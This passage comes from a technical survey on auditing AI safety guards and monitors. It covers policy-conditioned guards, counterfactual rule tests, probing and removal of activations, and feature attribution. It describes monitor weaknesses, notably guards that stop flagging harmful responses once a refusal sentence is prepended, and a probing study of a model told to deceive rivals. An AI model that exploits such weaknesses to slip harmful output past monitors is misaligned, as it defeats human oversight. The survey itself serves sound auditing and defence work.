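| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, immediate answer | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

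All the fast monitors performed close to chance except a small neural network that the researchers trained on the crossed cases, and even that was a poor monitor. The Llama judge did far better when it could write out its reasoning before answering.

The reasoning result comes from only 40 templates, with one prompt and one random seed. The 95% confidence interval for the share of templates with all four answers right runs from 58.9% to 85.4%. The judge also used much more computation than when it had to answer immediately. Sadhu and colleagues therefore conclude only that a model can solve the benchmark. They leave open whether a monitor needs to reason step by step to do so, and whether such reasoning would be enough.

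The judge's two scores also suggest a problem with the term "rule blindness". The model was given the same rule both times and could usually apply it when it could work through the problem before answering. When it had to answer immediately, it may have failed because it couldn't look up a limit and compare two numbers in one step. A monitor that ignores the rule and a monitor that can't finish the calculation both score near 0.5 here. An auditor could tell them apart by adding easier templates, such as rules that allow the lighter checks for one type of account and forbid them for the other, whatever the balance.

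### Citing a rule and applying it

LPG (Latent Policy Guard; Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) is the most interesting failure in the table, because its developers designed it to tie each verdict to a specific rule. It receives a numbered list of rules and a conversation, and answers "safe" or, for example, "unsafe, policy 3". Before answering, it computes ten intermediate vectors in place of written reasoning. Li and colleagues varied the list of rules between training examples so that the guard could not memorise rules or their order.

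Researchers found that existing monitors often failed a simple removal test. They took unsafe cases and deleted only the rules each case violated, which should change the verdict to safe. The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, and in 82% when it could reason first. For DynaGuard-8B, a specialised policy-conditioned guard, it changed in only 36%.

When Li and colleagues deleted every rule, all three monitors mostly answered "safe" and their F1 scores fell below 6%, so the monitors did respond to the policy as a whole. But many of their verdicts did not depend on the particular rule that the case broke.

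Sadhu and colleagues then ran a similar test on LPG itself. They used 200 violating cases from the crossed benchmark, each with a list containing the rule it violated and four unrelated rules. LPG flagged 182 of the cases. The table shows how many of those verdicts became "safe" after each change to the list.

| Change to the list of rules | Should become safe | Became safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the violated rule | 100% | 7.1% |
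| Delete the violated rule, keep the others | 100% | 44.5% |
| Delete all rules | 100% | 44.5% |
| Add more unrelated rules | 0% | 2.7% |

The researchers reversed a rule by replacing it with the other rule from the same template, which permits the conduct. This changed 13 of the 182 verdicts (7.1%). Shuffling the list of rules, which should not affect the verdicts, changed 7.5% of verdicts, so reversing a rule had about as much effect as reordering the list.

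LPG nevertheless cited the right rule in 91–95% of cases. The other four rules came from different domains, so LPG could identify the rule about bank accounts from the case's topic alone. A correct citation therefore doesn't show that the guard went on to apply the rule, but an operator who sees "unsafe, policy 3" next to a relevant policy 3 could easily assume that it did.

The 7.1% figure has the same weakness as the AUROC scores, because the reversed rules also require a numeric comparison. The deletion results avoid this problem because removing the relevant rule left nothing to compare, and LPG still flagged more than half of the cases. Many of its verdicts seem to depend on the scenario alone, and some of the others seem to depend on whether the list contains a rule about the right topic.

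On DynaBench, giving LPG the correct policy lowered its AUROC from 0.913 to 0.681. A policy from an unrelated case lowered it to 0.687. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that long policies push part of the conversation out of LPG's limited input, and the conversation in this benchmark contains words that give away the label.

Asking a model to cite the rule first doesn't seem to help much. In the follow-up study, the researchers had their judges copy out the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. On the cases where no change to the rule had altered Llama-3.3-70B's verdict, this didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.8 points. But the researchers measured only accuracy, which was already high on these cases. They didn't repeat the deletions and reversals to see whether the verdicts now depended more on the rule.

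### Judges that do respond to the policy

Some general-purpose models respond strongly to a change of policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had language models judge records of what AI agents did, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. The two policies covered the same risks but differed in wording, such as "any violation" in the strict policy and "clear and significant violations" in the lenient one. The switch changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, and almost every change was from unsafe to safe.

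This rules out the idea that language models generally ignore rules, but it is weaker evidence that they apply rules correctly, because a lenient policy could make a judge more permissive about everything. Weng and colleagues drew their 200 cases from a pool that human annotators had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differed for half of the pool. If the 200 cases had the same balance, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141, all in the expected direction, so at least some of those changes would have been wrong.

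The same paper tested the reverse requirement, that a judge should give the same verdict when the policy's wording changes but its meaning does not. Three annotators checked that the rewritten policies were equivalent. The most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions to the front of the policy, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it changed 9.1% more verdicts than running the same prompt again. Both tests are necessary because a judge that ignores the policy would pass the rewording test.

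In Weng and colleagues' tests, real changes of policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, and rewording changed far fewer. The larger GPT-5.6-sol changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy became lenient, but no more than usual when only the wording changed. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change "with comparable strength".

GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts in 6.8% of comparisons between runs of the same prompt. That is about as large as the effect of deleting the rule in the follow-up study by Sadhu and colleagues, though that study used different models. An auditor who reports how many verdicts change when the rule changes should also report how many change when the same prompt is run again.

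### The same image under different policies

Image guards can be tested the same way. A photograph showing nudity in a medical setting may be acceptable on a site for medical education and forbidden on one for children. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that most image benchmarks use a single fixed policy and so cannot measure whether a guard adapts.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, PolicyShiftBench. Its 2,000 cases use only 265 images, and 262 of those images appear both in cases where the policy allows them and in cases where it forbids them. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon. A program then applied the policy to the majority answers to produce each case's label. Human reviewers who judged the cases without seeing the labels agreed with them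 88–90% of the time.

The main measure is the Policy Shift Score. For each image and category of risk, it takes every pair of cases whose correct verdicts differ, and counts a pair as correct only if the guard gets both right:

score = average over images and categories of (correct pairs / all such pairs)

A guard that always gives the same verdict on an image scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

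| Guard or model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but a tiny Policy Shift Score. Its F1 of 59.2 is not evidence that it uses the policy, because about half of the cases are violations and a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67. Its accuracy was 52%, barely better than chance.

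PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues trained themselves, started from a model that scored 4.8. They first trained it on images with varying policies, changing the order and labels of the rules each time. They then added pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that forbids it and one with a policy that allows it. If s₁ and s₂ are the guard's scores for "unsafe" under the forbidding and the allowing policy, the training penalty for a pair is

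max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

so the guard is penalised until the forbidding policy raises its score by at least a margin m. This is similar to training a probe on matched prompts, except that here the case stays the same and the rule differs.

After the first stage alone, the guard scored 83.1 on the kinds of policy used in training and 57.5 on policies held out from training. After the second stage, it scored 73.8 and 70.4. The matched pairs thus raised the guard's score on new policies but lowered it on familiar ones, and the average rose by only about two points. The guard scored lower when trained to write out its reasoning than when trained to answer directly, in contrast to the judge on the crossed benchmark.

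*SingGuard* (2026) describes similar training data. Its developers edited rules, for example by adding an exemption or narrowing the scope, and relabeled the same content under the new rule. They also varied the format, from full text to bare titles, so that the guard could not rely on the rules' order or length.

Guards can also fail in the opposite direction, by reacting to the rule and ignoring the case. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged images against unrelated rules. The model wrongly found a violation in 12.1% of cases overall, and in 52.8% when the rule was about dangerous organisations and individuals. Splitting each rule into small, neutrally worded questions about the image reduced the overall rate to 2.0%. Reversing a rule might not expose this failure, so an auditor also has to pair alarming rules with harmless,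 unrelated cases.

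## Reading a guard's internal states: what is encoded and what is used

Changing a case or a rule shows how a guard's verdict responds, but not what happens inside the guard between the text and the verdict. An auditor who has the guard's weights can also examine its activations, usually with a diagnostic probe.

### Fitting a diagnostic probe to a guard

Suppose an auditor suspects that a guard treats refusals as safe. The auditor collects responses with and without a refusal, labels them only by whether they contain one, and fits a linear probe to the guard's activations on half of them, for example at the last token before the verdict. The auditor then tests the probe on the other half. The auditor usually repeats this at every layer, because information can become easier or harder to read from one layer to the next.

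If the probe is right on 97% of the held-out responses, that shows the property is decodable at this layer, but not that the harm verdict depends on it. For many guards, the result would be unsurprising. Five of the nine guards that Feng and colleagues tested for the refusal shortcut also classify whether a response is a refusal, so they have to represent refusals somewhere.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the concepts a model expresses, in its activations or outputs, from those it relies on for a decision. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender as long as the score doesn't depend on gender. Similarly, a guard may need to represent refusals for its refusal verdict, and it uses refusal as a shortcut only if its harm verdict relies on that representation.

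A guard can also encode a risk that its verdict fails to reflect. *Agent Safety From Within* tested guards on records of AI agents' actions. When one record in a pair contained harmful content and the other didn't, the guards' outputs ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time. They did much worse when the danger came from the tool the agent called, even though a direction in the guards' activations separated safe uses from unsafe ones.

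As a control, the same study applied the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, which should not affect the safety of its actions. The internal direction then performed near chance, so it was not just detecting edited text. These guards apparently encoded information about unsafe tool use that their verdicts largely did not reflect.

### Control tasks and selectivity

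A probe is a trained classifier, so it may have learned the property from its training examples instead of finding it in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags.

For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be an adverb and "run" always a comma. The model has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

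selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large neural network learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Testing on held-out text doesn't reveal this kind of memorisation because most of the words in that text also occur in the training text.

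Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes the word easier to identify.

Their control needs adapting for a guard because the label usually applies to a whole response. An auditor could give each common opening phrase a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe learns these random labels as easily as it learns "contains a refusal", it may have learned the refusal label by memorising stock openings.

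### Properties that occur together

A selective probe can still respond to the wrong property if it is correlated with the right one, even when the right one would be enough. Suppose that for each response a guard stores a number r, which is positive for refusals, and a number h, which is positive for harmless content. The auditor's data contain four kinds of response.

| Response | r | h |
|---|---|---|
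| Harmless refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer | −1 | −1 |
| Emphatic refusal followed by harmful help | 3 | −1 |
| Harmless answer, clearly not a refusal | −3 | 1 |

The sign of r identifies every refusal, so a probe has no need of h. With r alone, the closest responses lie at a distance of 1 from the probe's decision boundary. A probe that instead uses

(r + h) / √2

is also always right, and every response lies about 1.41 from its boundary. Training methods that seek the widest margin prefer the second probe, which gives harmlessness as much weight as refusal.

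Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a general version of this result. They assume very favourable conditions, in which the model stores the concept separately from everything else and the concept's own features predict the label perfectly. A widest-margin probe will still use another feature if that feature also predicts the label for the examples nearest the boundary. Tilting the probe slightly towards the other feature moves those examples further from the boundary, and the remaining examples are far enough away that the tilt doesn't narrow the margin.

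Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting a probe, approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues long enough. In practice, auditors stop earlier or penalise large weights, which can change the amount of tilt. Still, the proof shows that a probe can use a correlated property even when the intended one is easy to read. In WildGuardMix, every labelled refusal is also labelled unharmful, so a probe trained to detect refusal could easily end up partly detecting harmlessness.

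If two properties always match in the examples, the labels cannot determine which one a probe should learn. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with the language model Gemma-2-9B, trained to play a game. The prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials might have learned either.

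On rival trials, where the two properties are opposites, this probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006 at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The comparison shows only that the bit was still decodable, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and the prompt stated the bit.

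Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed the problem. In a related experiment on a Llama model, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

An auditor would create the same ambiguity by comparing harmless refusals with harmful answers, because the labels "refusal" and "harmless" would then apply to exactly the same responses. The probe's data, like the counterfactual tests, must include harmful responses that contain a refusal and harmless responses that don't.

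### Removing a property from the activations

Even a probe that reads exactly the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, an auditor can remove the property from the activations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context.

They first fitted a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the probe's direction from every activation vector. For a direction w of length 1, an activation vector x becomes

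x′ = x − (w·x) w

They then fitted a new probe to the altered vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the resulting vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because removing enough directions of any kind will damage a model.

BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal. The table shows its accuracy afterwards for five of the six properties.

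| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | After removing property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
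| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information didn't harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. Six points are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase example alone shows that decodable information can go unused at the layer tested. Removing information about grammatical relations did harm predictions, but removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage, so that result is much less informative.

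Kumar and colleagues object that errors in the probe carry over to amnesic probing. In the invented example, a harmless response with an especially emphatic refusal might have r = 3 and h = 1. Removing the tilted probe's direction leaves r = 1 and h = −1. A guard that relied only on h would now classify the response as harmful. The auditor would see the verdict change after "removing refusal" and wrongly conclude that the guard relied on refusals.

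In experiments that also used models other than guards, the removal method destroyed more of the information needed for the main task as the two properties became more correlated, until the main classifier could only guess.

As a second control for this kind of collateral damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the true value of the removed property and retrained its output layer. If performance didn't recover, they had removed more than they intended. But for a guard, this control would be weakest when it is most needed, because if nearly every refusal in the data is harmless, the restored refusal label can substitute for lost information about harm. Performance may then recover even if too much was removed.

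### Refitting the probe after removal

Many researchers remove only the one direction that their first probe found. If the output hardly changes, they conclude that the model didn't need the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, using a model that stores the same value y twice:

x = (y, y)

Suppose a model's internal state holds two copies of y, (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), so the probe fails, but a new probe can still read y from the second copy, and so can the model. If the model had been using the first copy, its performance would have collapsed even though y was still there. Neither unchanged performance nor a collapse would therefore show whether the model needs y.

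Real models behaved much like this example. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of digits is odd or even. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly fitted probe recovered almost all of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

Removing many directions, as in amnesic probing, showed that information that had appeared unnecessary was essential for most of these models. On the odd-or-even task and a task that involves tracking a sequence of rearrangements, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model type. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%.

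After removing a direction from a guard's internal states, an auditor can check whether the information is still there by fitting just one more probe. If the auditor removes a "refusal" direction and the new probe still detects refusals, an unchanged verdict is not evidence that the guard ignores refusals, because it may be using the information that remains. Fomin suspected this kind of redundancy when removing shortcut features had little effect.

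Thorough removal is harder in larger models. Jiang removed up to 256 directions in two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, but the probe's performance fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. Many guards have billions of parameters and much longer activation vectors, so an auditor may have to report how much of the property remains after removal.

A property can still be encoded when a linear probe for it performs at chance. Suppose one coordinate is +1 or −1, equally often, when a response contains a refusal, and 0 when it doesn't. Its average is 0 in both cases, so a linear probe finds nothing, but its square separates the two perfectly. Fel and colleagues found that linear removal in vision models could leave information that a quadratic classifier recovered. In one of Jiang's runs, a linear probe fell to chance but the model still solved the task.

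### Which features carry the effect

One common way to investigate which concepts make up a useful probe is to compare its direction with the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder and list the features that align with it most closely. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those features also influence what the model does.

One study used a probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B, a general chat model, while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. The probe's direction clearly affected the model's answers, since removing it changed 18.1% of them. The study then removed different sets of 16 SAE features and measured both the share of answers that changed and how far the probe's score moved.

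| 16 features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both the alignment and sensitivity rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Greatest local effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most closely aligned features had only about a third of the behavioural effect of the whole direction. Alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 contributes nothing when its activation is 0, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 10 contributes 3. Selecting features by their contributions recovered nearly the full effect, so the probe did provide useful information about the model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues mainly studied one probe at one layer and caution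 that the result may not generalise.

A probe that detects the truth better can also have less influence on behaviour. In one version of the secret-bit game, Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations in varying amounts. When the true bit was 1, adding the direction from the probe fitted on both ally and rival trials produced truthful answers to rivals at rates that ranged only from 37% to 52%. With the direction from the ally-only probe, which was much worse at detecting the truth, the rates ranged from 16% to 93%.

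A probe's score and the model's output can depend on largely separate features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which features in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the next token. When the features that contributed only to the score were removed, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the token never changed. Removing the features that contributed only to the token changed it every time but barely changed the average score, which was 101.8.

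Removing the features common to both lowered the score to 36.5 and changed the token in 38% of cases, so the separation was incomplete. The separation is also less surprising in a model that only continues text. Such a model can detect a toxic quotation in a harassment report even when the toxicity doesn't affect what is likely to come next. A guard's next token is often its verdict, so the same experiment on a guard would directly test whether the verdict depends on what the probe detects.

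A model may use a property even if a probe reads it poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model trained to count objects. They copied activations from an image with two objects into the model while it processed an image with one. In the middle layers, copying the activations at a single object's position could change the count from one to two, although probes recovered the count poorly from such positions. In the final layers, probes at these positions were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations had no effect.

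The model had probably already passed the count on to the position where it gives its answer. An auditor who examined only the layer with the best probe accuracy would therefore have looked in the wrong place. None of these four experiments used a guard, but they give good reasons not to infer what a guard uses from probe accuracy alone.

### Switching off the refusal shortcut

For the strongest intervention on real guards, Feng and colleagues searched directly for the components that produce the refusal shortcut, rather than relying on a diagnostic probe. They considered each guard's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the neurons in its other layers.

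For each guard, they selected 300 cases in which adding a refusal sentence at the start of a harmful response had changed the verdict. They then learned an on/off switch for every component while leaving the guard's weights fixed. The switches divide the components into a set K to keep and a set S to remove. Training minimised

10 · L_correct(K) + L_shortcut(S) + 10 · size(S)

The first term is small if the kept components reproduce the guard's normal outputs on ordinary refusals and compliant answers. The second is small if the guard running on the other components reproduces the mistaken verdicts. The third limits the size of S. The researchers then permanently switched off the components in S. For the two GuardReasoner models, they changed the training examples somewhat to allow for the models' written reasoning.

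The table shows WildGuardTest results before and after the change. A flip is a harmful response that the guard stops flagging once a refusal sentence is added. Precision is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Guard | Components switched off | Flips | Harmful responses caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 8.6% | 37.7% → 2.9% | 67% → 72% | 87% → 81% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 2.7% | 21.7% → 11.7% | 74% → 77% | 83% → 76% |
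| GuardReasoner-8B | 4.3% | 16.0% → 8.5% | 76% → 78% | 84% → 83% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 1.6% | 18.1% → 0.4% | 64% → 77% | 70% → 56% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 1.9% | 6.4% → 0.4% | 62% → 77% | 83% → 71% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.9% | 8.9% → 0.4% | 77% → 73% | 76% → 73% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.7% | 6.0% → 0.0% | 81% → 82% | 77% → 76% |

The average flip rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. It also fell for refusal sentences in places the researchers had not used for training. The average dropped from 12.17% to 2.82% with the sentence at the end of the response, and from 20.35% to 4.14% on the Aegis2.0 test set with the sentence at the start.

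Some of the improvement may come from guards flagging more responses of every kind. Both LlamaGuard3 models caught many more harmful responses after the change, but their precision fell by 12 to 14 points, so they also raised more false alarms. A guard that is more likely to label any response harmful will flip less often, whatever sentence is added. This can't explain the Qwen3Guard results, where the flips almost disappeared and the guards became no more likely to flag ordinary responses. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components would help measure how much of the effect is specific to the shortcut.

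The guards also remained good at recognising refusals. For the five guards that report refusals, the F1 score for refusals changed by at most 2.11 points, and the average share of genuine refusals recognised fell from 98.9% to 96.9%. When a refusal sentence was added to harmful answers, these guards mistook an average of 7.7% of them for refusals, compared with 25.3% before. The guards evidently still represented refusals but relied on them less when judging harm, which is what an operator would want.

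This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because the intervention changed verdicts in the predicted way. But the researchers had to know the cue beforehand and have hundreds of cases in which it caused an error. An auditor can therefore use the method to locate and weaken a shortcut that behavioural tests have found, but not to discover one that nobody suspects.

### Using probes to choose what to test

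An auditor may have a long list of suspected cues, and probes might help to decide which to test first. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fitted one probe for the correct label and another for a possible shortcut, and compared their directions. If w_c and w_s are the two weight vectors, their entanglement is

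|w_c·w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

This measure is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. Singh fitted both probes on balanced examples, where the shortcut didn't predict the label. Balancing matters for a guard too, because correlated examples could make the two probes' directions more similar even if the guard represented the properties separately.

The experiments used two small language models trained as classifiers, not guards. Singh planted two shortcuts in a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In one, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third shortcut occurs naturally in a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because the answer is more likely to be yes when the sentences share many words.

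When 99% of the training examples followed the shortcut, the models became less accurate on data where it no longer helped. For capitals and shared words, entanglement tended to rise with the loss of accuracy. For the speaker labels, entanglement was below 0.01 at the end of training, although a probe could identify the speaker almost perfectly. Singh concludes that entanglement is a better sign of a harmful shortcut than how well a probe can decode the cue.

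The speaker labels are a problem for that conclusion. Accuracy was still 14.0 points lower for one model and 11.5 points lower for the other on reviews without the labels than on reviews with them. The gaps for shared words were only slightly larger, at 15.0 and 13.0 points. A classifier can add a score for sentiment to a score for the speaker, and the speaker will then affect the verdict even if the two directions are perpendicular.

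Singh also trained models with a penalty on entanglement. Accuracy without the shortcut rose for capitals and shared words but not for speaker labels, as the theory predicts. But all four gains were exactly 10.0 points, which is an odd coincidence, so independent replication is important.

High entanglement between harm and a suspected cue in a guard would be a good reason to test that cue early. The counterfactual test would still be worth running when entanglement is low, since the speaker labels would have shown low entanglement and still done considerable damage.

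## Scoring input words by feature attribution

Most of the methods so far, from counterfactual tests to switching off components, start from a cue that the auditor already suspects. Feature attribution seems not to need one, because it scores each word in an input by how much it contributes to the monitor's output. If "kill" gets the highest score in a harmless question about software, the auditor has apparently found a surface cue without guessing it first.

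Whether that is true depends on what the scores measure. Two of the most common methods are SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and integrated gradients. Both compare the input with a baseline that represents the absence of information, then divide the difference in the monitor's output among the words.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the words of a prompt as the players. To measure the contribution of "kill", it keeps some of the other words, replaces the rest with the baseline, and records how much restoring "kill" raises the output. The increase can depend on which other words are present, so SHAP averages it over every possible set of them.

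Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give the version that most software uses. For a monitor f and an input x with p words, the score of word j is

φ_j = E_X [ Σ_S ω(|S|) · ( f(x_S∪{j}, X_rest) − f(x_S, X_rest) ) ]

Here S runs over all sets of words that leave out j. The words in S keep their values from the input, and the rest take theirs from a baseline X. If there are several baselines, such as a sample of the training data, E_X averages over them. The weight for a set of i words is

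ω(i) = i! (p − i − 1)! / p!

which gives equal importance to every order in which the words could be added. In a prompt of 30 words, there are more than 500 million sets for each word, so software estimates the sum from a sample.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs access to the monitor's internals. A text model first turns each token into a vector of numbers, and the gradient measures how quickly the output changes as one of those numbers changes. The gradient at the input itself can be misleading, because a monitor that is already certain hardly reacts to small changes, even in the word that made it certain. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

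IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

A token's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector. The baseline is usually a vector of zeros or the vector of a special padding or mask token. The method relies partly on the monitor's behaviour at points between the baseline and the input, which don't correspond to any text.

SHAP and, for sufficiently smooth models, integrated gradients have a property called completeness. The scores add up to the difference between the monitor's output on the input and its average output on the baseline:

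φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p = f(x) − E_X f(X)

The scores are also linear, in that if the monitor adds up a separate function of each word, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then word j gets the score it would get if f_j were the whole monitor. These properties make the scores look like a full account of the output.

### Two monitors with the same scores

Such an account can leave out information. In an invented example, two monitors react only to the words "kill" and "process", and a higher output means more suspicion.

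| Words present | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "kill" only | 1 | 0.5 |
| "process" only | 0 | −0.5 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

Monitor A scores "kill" as alarming by itself but gives it no weight when "process" shows that the subject is software. Monitor B only adds up points for words, half a point for "kill" and minus half a point for "process".

The auditor scores the words "kill" and "process" in "How do I kill a process?", using a text with neither word as the baseline. With two words, both weights in the SHAP formula are ½. For monitor A, adding "kill" raises the output by 1 when "process" is absent and by 0 when it is present, so "kill" scores 0.5. Adding "process" changes the output by 0 without "kill" and by −1 with it, so "process" scores −0.5. For monitor B, "kill" always adds 0.5 and "process" always subtracts 0.5, so the scores are the same as for monitor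 A.

Integrated gradients also gives monitors A and B the same scores. Let k and q be 1 when "kill" and "process" are present, respectively, and 0 when they are absent. The natural formulas are k(1 − q) for monitor A and (k − q)/2 for monitor B. For both, integrating the gradients along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) again gives 0.5 for "kill" and −0.5 for "process".

But deleting "kill" from the question leaves monitor A's output at 0 and lowers monitor B's to −0.5, so only monitor B's output on this question depends on the word. An auditor who relied on the attribution scores would wrongly conclude that both monitors use the same shortcut.

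The score of 0.5 for monitor A averages the situation the user asked about with another, a text that contains "kill" but not "process". The plain gradient at the input avoids this. For "kill", it is 0 in monitor A and 0.5 in monitor B. Averaging over all four combinations of words as baselines also gives these two monitors different scores, but it gives the same scores to other pairs of monitors that behave differently.

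### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem with complete and linear methods. In their setting, a user wants to know how the output would respond if one feature of one input changed by up to δ. For a suspected surface cue, the user must decide whether the output stays the same or moves by at least ε. The user sees only the attribution scores and may apply any rule to them.

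Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that it correctly clears a model that ignores the feature, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly identifies a model that depends on it. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the user considers possible. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flagging each feature by a coin flip gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a specificity of at most 0.1, which the user could match by ignoring the scores and flagging 90% of features at random.

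The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include some values more than δ away from it. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave near the input in the way the user is asking about and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can behave this way.

When a model has a single feature, completeness makes the feature's score equal to f(x) minus the average output on the baseline. Some of the baseline's values lie away from x, so changing the function there can produce any score without changing the function near x. A function that is flat near x and one that is steep there can therefore both have a score of 0, or both a score of 1. Linearity extends this to many features, because in a model that adds up such functions, each feature's score is the score of its own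 function. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that the output doesn't depend on a feature, and a positive score doesn't prove that increasing the feature would increase the output.

This is a worst-case result, and a guard trained on real text may behave nothing like the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attribution scores predicted which changes would strongly affect the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case.

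Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on the images. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, while LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people read heatmaps by region. None of the datasets contained text.

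### What the theorem leaves open

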